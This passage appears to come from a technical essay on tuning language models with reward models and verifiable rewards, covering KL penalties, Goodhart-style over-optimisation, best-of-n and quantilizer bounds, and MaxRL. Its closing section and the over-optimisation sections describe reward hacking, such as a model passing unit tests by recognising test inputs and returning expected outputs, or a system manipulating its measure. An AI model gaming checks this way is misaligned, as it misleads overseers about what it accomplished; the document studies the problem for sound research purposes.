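The objection is strongest for factual errors, which people can often locate. Even then, it doesn't settle which loss to use, because lowering the probability of "50" doesn't determine which token should replace it. The objection is weaker for faults that can't be traced to particular tokens. For example, a summary can leave out the main point of a post even though every token in it may be correct. In the Reddit experiment, readers rated the tuned models higher on accuracy, coherence and coverage, with the largest gain in coverage, which measures how much of the important information a summary includes. This supports scoring whole summaries, although the tuned models also wrote longer ones, which probably helped with coverage.

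### The best model under a penalty

Tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the likelihood-trained model. Write p₀ for that starting model, q for the model being tuned, and β for the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p₀).

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from producing only one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

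The best possible q has a simple formula, which takes four steps to derive.

1. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into Σ q(y) × [r(y) − β ln(q(y) / p₀(y))], with the sum running over all possible outputs y.
2. Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β ln [q(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define q*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. These probabilities add up to 1, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*).
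4. The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only if q = q*. The optimum is therefore q*.

Take the three translations of "Le train est parti" again, and suppose the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 0.9.

| Output | Score | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is a party | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The train left | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1 |
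| The train departed | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0 |

A moderate penalty nearly removes the wrong translation and keeps both good ones. Without a penalty, a difference of 0.1 is enough to eliminate a translation that readers like almost as much.

Tuning had lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, the log-likelihood of ordinary pre-training text. This greatly reduced the declines without making the contractors like the answers less. Likelihood serves here as a second proxy during tuning, as it did when Paulus and colleagues mixed it with ROUGE.

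### The starting model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for q* has the form of Bayes' rule. The likelihood-trained model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. For example, q* is exactly the distribution of five-star tunes if β is 1 and the score is the logarithm of the probability that a rater gives a tune five stars.

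On this view, tuning keeps what the model learned from text and reweights the outputs according to their scores. Any output with zero probability under p₀ keeps zero probability. The penalty is part of the definition of the target, because maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward were perfect. The model could then answer every request for a poem with the same excellent poem, which few people want.

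They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because it leads to degenerate text without a penalty, and because another method, which minimises a divergence but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised version. Mathematically, the penalised objective can be correctly described as either reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference. But training stops long before it reaches the optimum, and a model that starts at p₀ and takes a limited number of steps stays fairly close to p₀ even without a penalty. So the Bayesian reading describes the target of training better than it describes an actual training run.

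Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their account does not explain why the reward in such training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives developers little help in choosing β. It also takes the reward model as given, so if that model gives high scores to bad outputs, the posterior will contain more of them.

### Where the true reward peaks

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model by tuning several models with progressively weaker penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation they got worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with lower human preference. When the researchers selected the best of many samples by ROUGE instead, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the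 reward models.

This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." To measure the effect precisely, researchers would need a very large number of human verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

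They optimised the proxy score in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the change in true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

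The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for 64 samples. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take 24 million samples. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because each extra nat requires almost three times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

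In these experiments, the KL penalty had no advantage over stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but not the true reward, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Distance was also a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement.

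The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the effect in the experiment. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is evidently an imperfect substitute for a person, and the experiment measures only the gap between the two reward models, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

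### Later tests of the curve

The same rise and fall appears when there is no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for q* gives

r(y) = β ln (q*(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so the term with Z cancels. Developers can therefore fit the language model itself to people's choices, an approach they call direct alignment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. A correction for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

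Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share s of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the tuned model stays within K nats of the starting model on average, then

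gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}).

The distance limits the gain to at most σ√(2K), which is the minimum of the upper bound K/t + tσ²/2 over positive t. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2sM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest, so the gain can't exceed the expected value of the best of those 2sM.

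The second limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops the gain from growing once the distance passes about 13 nats. In this model, developers should let the distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M itself fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for its square root. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't cover reinforcement learning, because the researchers only selected or reweighted answers from the starting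 model. A reward model also took the place of people, as it had in earlier work.

### When a proxy helps and when it harms

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to make optimisation harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of an output then rises in a straight line with its proxy score, with slope

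variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise).

If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. More selection would still always help, but in their experiments the true reward peaked and then fell, so the errors must have been of another kind.

Aouad and colleagues use a more general condition in one of their proofs, that the proxy score of each response equals its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Under this condition, any tuned model's average true reward equals its average proxy score, so raising one raises the other, however strongly training optimises the score. Optimisation can do harm only if the proxy is too high for some outputs and training makes those outputs more common.

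Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may give high scores to extremely long ones, which people dislike. A simple calculation shows how few such outputs are needed to cause the problem. The true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, one output in 10,000 also has a flaw that gives it the highest proxy score, although its true reward is −5.

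| Samples (N) | Average true reward, noise only | Average true reward, noise and rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −2.16 |

A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably miss the flaw. The flaw hardly matters with 100 samples, but with 10,000 the program finds it 63% of the time.

Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that includes two further ways a proxy can fail. First, a proxy such as length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding words does not add information. Second, the system may manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

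Collecting fresh comparisons is one remedy for over-optimisation, as the Pong experiment suggested. Gao and colleagues considered training a new reward model k times along the way. They calculated that if a and b stayed the same and the distances added up, both the peak gain and its distance from the starting model would be k times as large. They did not test this, and expected it to fail for large k. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models or lowering uncertain scores reduced over-optimisation.

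### Staying near the starting model

Best-of-N sampling limits the chance of a harmful output even if the reward model scores harmful outputs highest, because it can only return one of the N samples drawn from the starting model. If harmful outputs have a total probability h under that model, the chance that at least one appears among the samples is 1 − (1 − h)^N, which is at most N × h. For example, if h is one in a million and N is 64, the chance is below 64 in a million.

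A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A model can raise the probability of that harmful output from one in a million to one in ten, a factor of 100,000, and still be only 1.06 nats from the starting model. Best-of-64 is about three times as far away but can't raise any output's probability more than 64-fold. The KL divergence is an average, so a large change in one rare output's probability adds little to it. The penalised optimum q* limits the factor if the scores are bounded, but Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, the factor is at most e⁴, or about 55.

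The same reasoning lies behind the quantilizer, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a utility maximiser. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by estimated utility and draws one at random from a top fraction, such as 1/64. Each output in that fraction becomes 64 times as probable, and the probability of every other output drops to zero, so the expected harm is at most 64 times that of the base distribution.

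For the same limit, the quantilizer selects slightly higher-ranked outputs, averaging the 99.2nd percentile compared with the 98.5th for best-of-64. A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 6,400 outputs and choosing one at random from the best 100. Each harmful output in the sample has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, so the limit is still 64 × h.

The guarantee gets weaker as N grows. A harm that the starting model produces with a probability of one in a million could occur in nearly 6% of answers at N = 60,000, the largest value in Gao's experiment, and in 63% at N = 1,000,000. Even at N = 64, a service that gives ten million answers a day could produce 640 harmful ones, compared with 10 from the starting model.

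Correlated harms are harder to control. The one-in-a-million probability may be an average over prompts. If the harm has a probability of 10% on one prompt in 100,000 and never occurs on the rest, the overall limit still holds, but best-of-64 could choose a harmful output 99.9% of the time on those prompts. Harm can also build up over several choices. If a program selects the best of 64 options at each of 20 steps in a plan, the probability of a particular plan can rise by a factor of 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The limit of 64 applies only if the program samples complete plans and selects once.

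The argument also assumes that the starting model is safe. If it writes insecure code in 5% of programs, the limit is 64 × 5%, which is more than 100% and therefore meaningless. A reward model that favours the insecure versions could raise their share to 96%. A likelihood-trained model copies the mistakes in its data, so it is likely to produce common harms from the start.

The factor-of-N limit also applies to good outputs, just as a five-star label could not make a rare masterpiece likely. To make a rare good output likely, developers need either a better starting model or so much optimisation that the limit no longer offers useful protection against bad ones.

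## Is reinforcement learning a replacement for likelihood or an approximation to it?

In mathematics and coding, a program can often score an output without a reward model. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training follows likelihood pre-training, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

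A reward for correct answers is much closer to what people want than the probability of recorded text. But maximising that reward is closely related to maximising a different kind of likelihood.

### The likelihood of being correct

Suppose a model calculates 12 × 13 and writes out its working. It gives probability 0.1 to the solution 120 + 36 = 156, 0.05 to 130 + 26 = 156, and the remaining 0.85 to solutions with wrong answers. If the training data contain only the first solution, likelihood training raises its probability and lowers that of all the others, including the second. An automatic check accepts both, so the probability p of a correct answer is 0.15.

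Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the probability of being correct, over all problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes maximising the average of ln p instead. This is the log-likelihood of being correct, and it doesn't depend on how any recorded solution is worded.

On a single problem, p and ln p rise together. Across many problems, the two objectives weight the problems differently, because the gradient of ln p is ∇p / p. A series expansion relates the two objectives.

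1. For p above 0 and up to 1, ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].
2. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which equals 1 − pass@k. Differentiating the series therefore gives ∇ ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …
3. Pass@1 is p itself, the expected reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps this first term and drops the rest.
4. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p, so the k-th term contributes (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p. The first T terms add up to ∇p × [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ] / p.

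Each objective therefore multiplies ∇p by a weight that depends only on p. The table also includes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that subtracts the average of a problem's rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation.

| Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First 16 terms | [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶] / p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
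| Likelihood of being correct | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |

The first term provides a share p of the full gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore approximates likelihood well on problems the model nearly always solves, but poorly on problems it solves once in a hundred attempts, where it keeps only 1% of the gradient. GRPO gives hard problems more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but it weights very easy ones just as heavily.

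### Dividing by the number of successes

The full series would need unlimited samples, but with N attempts, a small change to REINFORCE gives the first N terms. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by N. The new method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, REINFORCE multiplies its gradient by 1/16, while MaxRL leaves it unchanged.

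This works because the gradient of ln q, averaged over the model's correct solutions, equals ∇ ln p. The program finds at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and otherwise makes no update. The average update is therefore ∇p × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p, the sum of the first N terms. More attempts make the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but they bring the objective closer to likelihood only in MaxRL.

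The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where exact likelihood training is possible. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training. REINFORCE started from a low success rate and made hardly any progress.

They then trained a small transformer to solve a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a version of REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school maths problems, the older methods improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

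The largest test of MaxRL used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 maths problems with 16 attempts at each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single attempts. In seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, it also improved pass@k over both the GRPO model and the model before reinforcement learning. The results are encouraging, but they come from the team that devised the method and from fairly small models. The method also works only with pass-or-fail rewards.

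### Is likelihood the right target?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, had already shown that several common algorithms maximise different increasing functions of p:

| Algorithm | How it uses the attempts | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Counts each correct attempt equally | p |
| Rejection sampling | Averages over the correct attempts only | Nearly ln p |
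| GRPO | Divides rewards by their standard deviation | Nearly arcsin √p |

The third row follows from calculus, because a pass-or-fail reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and the reciprocal of that is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. The second row gives the same update as the basic form of MaxRL, before MaxRL adds a baseline.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. If a model is flexible enough, all these functions have the same optimum, a success probability of 1 on every problem. The choice of function matters when the model can't reach that optimum or training stops early, as is usual. They also object to calling the average of ln p a maximum-likelihood objective, except when a problem has a single correct output.

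Reinforcement learning can maximise the same objective as teacher forcing. A program could sample from the model until it produces the recorded text, and then raise the probability of that text. Davis and Recht point out that this maximises ordinary log-likelihood, though not very practically. Teacher forcing gets the same gradient without sampling.

Likelihood training can also be written as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu et al.) expresses cross-entropy as a policy gradient in which the recorded token earns a reward of one divided by its probability, and every other token earns zero. If the recorded token is "left" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the model would draw it a quarter of the time and earn a reward of 4 each time, so the average update equals the likelihood gradient.

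*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places likelihood on a scale of objectives that differ in how much weight they give to hard problems. It multiplies the gradient of each problem's success probability p by p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives likelihood, and higher values put even more weight on hard problems. At p = 0.01, the weight is 10 for γ = 0.5 and 1,000 for γ = 1.5.

The best value of γ depends on how people will use the model. Suppose the model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and a training step can improve either equally well. For a short step of fixed length, maximizing expected reward splits the step evenly and raises the sum of the two probabilities by 1.41 units, while maximizing likelihood puts nearly all of the step into the hard problem and raises the sum by only 1.02. But if people can check 100 attempts per problem, the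 model is already almost certain to solve the easy one, and the likelihood step improves pass@100 about 41% more than the expected-reward step does.

Zheng adds that giving more weight to rare successes makes the gradient noisier, and that some hard problems barely respond to training. The paper supports this with proofs and stylised examples rather than training runs, but the argument fits the school maths experiment, where the older methods led early and MaxRL led after long training.

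### New ability or better odds?

Reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's accuracy when it gets one attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after training by pass@k at large k, a rough measure of how many problems a model can solve at all. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

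| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the success rate of single attempts nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points. Most of that fall came after step 150, when the model was still getting much better at its training problems but only slightly better at new ones. Repeated training on the same 2,000 problems may therefore explain part of the fall.

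Pass@256 can fall this way because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If training on other problems lowers the success probability on one problem from 0.02 to 0.002, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts drops from 99% to 40%, while the average pass@1 hardly changes.

Yue and colleagues also compared the problems each model could solve. On a competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 with repeated sampling. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers then computed the probability of the trained model's solutions to two problems under the original model. They found that the original model was likely to write such solutions too, though two problems are a small sample.

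Some of the original model's successes could be luck. The answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and five of six competition problems. Luck therefore explains little of the original model's coverage.

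By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better than the original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training on such solutions can add new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they tested could not.

Several later results qualify this conclusion. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@256 to find problems at the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then applied GRPO. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with the earlier finding. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that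 reinforcement learning can find them unaided.

MaxRL is a stronger counterexample because it raised pass@k above that of the original model without a teacher. This suggests that the loss of coverage comes partly from the objective. MaxRL's developers suspect that GRPO's high weight on very easy problems contributes, but they have not tested this in detail. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the original.

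The dispute also depends on the number of attempts. A softmax gives every text some probability, so with enough samples the original model could produce any solution. Suppose training raises the success probability on a problem from one in a million to one half. The original model had only a 0.03% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so in practice the ability is new, even though training only changed a probability.

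### How a rare skill becomes the usual one

Changing probabilities can be valuable even when the model learns no new method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the task of multiplying a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. Some training examples give only the answer, while others also show each intermediate result of multiplying one number at a time.

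A network easily learns the long method, but finding the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard to learn from examples. Suppose a quarter of the examples use the long method. After likelihood training, the model writes a long, correct answer 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time it writes a short guess, which is right half the time, so 62.5% of its samples are right overall.

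Greedy decoding does worse, at 50%, because it always picks the short form. A long answer begins with the first number of the input, and half of the short guesses match that number. Among answers that begin this way, the ratio of long to short is 0.25 to 0.375, so stopping after that number is more probable than continuing. Continuing becomes more probable only when more than a third of the examples are long. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in experiments and proved it for a simplified model.

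Reinforcement learning can push the model over that threshold quickly. Suppose each round trains the model on its own correct answers until its outputs have the same mix of long and short answers. All the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the ratio of long to short. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is enough for greedy decoding to be right every time. If only 1% of the examples were long, it would take six rounds.

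In the experiment with 50 numbers, after likelihood training on about 13 million examples, the model still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding. A handful of reinforcement learning updates then raised its accuracy to 100%, while its answers grew from one token to 50. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the model had learned the individual steps. With 11 or 12 numbers, likelihood training alone eventually succeeded.

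The reward makes the long method more common because it depends on which answers are correct. More likelihood training on the same mixture would not, because a good predictor reproduces the share of long answers in its data. The experiment assumes that the data contain correct long solutions, even if they are rare. The researchers saw similar behaviour in a multiplication task and when they trained Llama models on mixtures of short and long maths solutions.

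### Why go through a reward model?

A correctness check provides information that the training text may not contain, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices adds no information about their preferences beyond the recorded comparisons. Developers could fit the language model directly to those comparisons, but training a reward model first tends to work better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why.

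Under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning on a learned reward model provably leads to the same language model as direct likelihood training on the comparisons. Suppose every reward model has the form r(y) = ln q(y) for some language model q. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons then selects the same q that direct likelihood training would. Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the output, and its optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is q(y) again.

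In practice, the routes led to different results in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, even though both used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the two-stage route, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from this route.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the training set brought almost no improvement, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimisation easier. The gap also remained when both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model.

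They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, just as checking the factors of a large number is much easier than finding them. If training tends to find simple functions first, it can produce a model that judges well from fewer comparisons than it needs to produce one that writes well. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the writing models that are optimal for some simple judging model, instead of all possible writing models.

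In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the writing model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a larger one did no better. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single task, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If it is right, reinforcement learning should help most where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as in many mathematical and programming problems.

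### Bringing reinforcement learning into earlier stages

Some researchers want to use reinforcement learning on ordinary text, where no program can check an answer. In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), the reward is itself a difference in log-likelihood. The model reads a prefix, writes a short thought, and then predicts the recorded next token:

reward = ln q(token | prefix, thought) − ln q̄(token | prefix)

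Here q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of "left" from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 0.693 nats. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the reward is −0.223 nats. The expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy due to the thought. The method therefore uses reinforcement learning to improve next-token prediction, but it updates only the probabilities of the thought's tokens.

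| Qwen3-1.7B | Average score | After the same further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| More ordinary pre-training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Writing thoughts takes extra computation, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP's advantage remained when ordinary pre-training got 35 times as much data to compensate. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions received the same further training, however, the advantage was only about five points in mathematics and six in science. Later training would therefore have provided much of the initial gain anyway.

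*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea at a later stage. The model writes several short continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the model turns each one into a list of internal features. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of human-written ones.

Suppose human writers choose "left" and "departed" equally often, and the features of these words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the human average is (0.5, 0.5). A model that always writes "left" has a loss of 0.5, while one that writes each word half the time has a loss of zero. A correctness check would score both models equally. In training, a continuation's reward increases with its similarity to the human text and decreases with its similarity to the model's other continuations, and REINFORCE estimates the gradient.

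On programming tasks, the method matched reinforcement learning from unit tests without using any tests, and beat ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning. Its practical objective includes a cross-entropy term, so feature matching may not explain all of the gain. Jelassi and colleagues also found that training on unit tests helped the model pass more tests but raised its cross-entropy on human-written solutions far above that of the original model, so training for correct answers can undo part of what likelihood training achieved.

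The accompanying paper, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), notes that each update is slower than in ordinary fine-tuning and recommends using the method after likelihood training. The method had been tried only on models of up to 7 billion parameters with short continuations. In both methods, reinforcement learning still starts from a likelihood-trained model.

### The check is also a proxy

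An automatic check measures only part of what people want. When Yue and colleagues read the trained model's solutions to six of the hardest competition problems it had solved, they found a valid solution for only four. The check had accepted answers to the other two based only on the final number. A program can likewise pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

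A better approximation to likelihood can make this worse. Suppose a model can't solve a hard programming problem, but one attempt in 100 passes the tests with such a trick, so its measured success probability is 0.01. Expected reward gives the trick a weight of 1, while the likelihood objective gives it a weight of 100, just as it would for a rare but genuine solution. This is the same over-optimisation problem, with a test program instead of a reward model.
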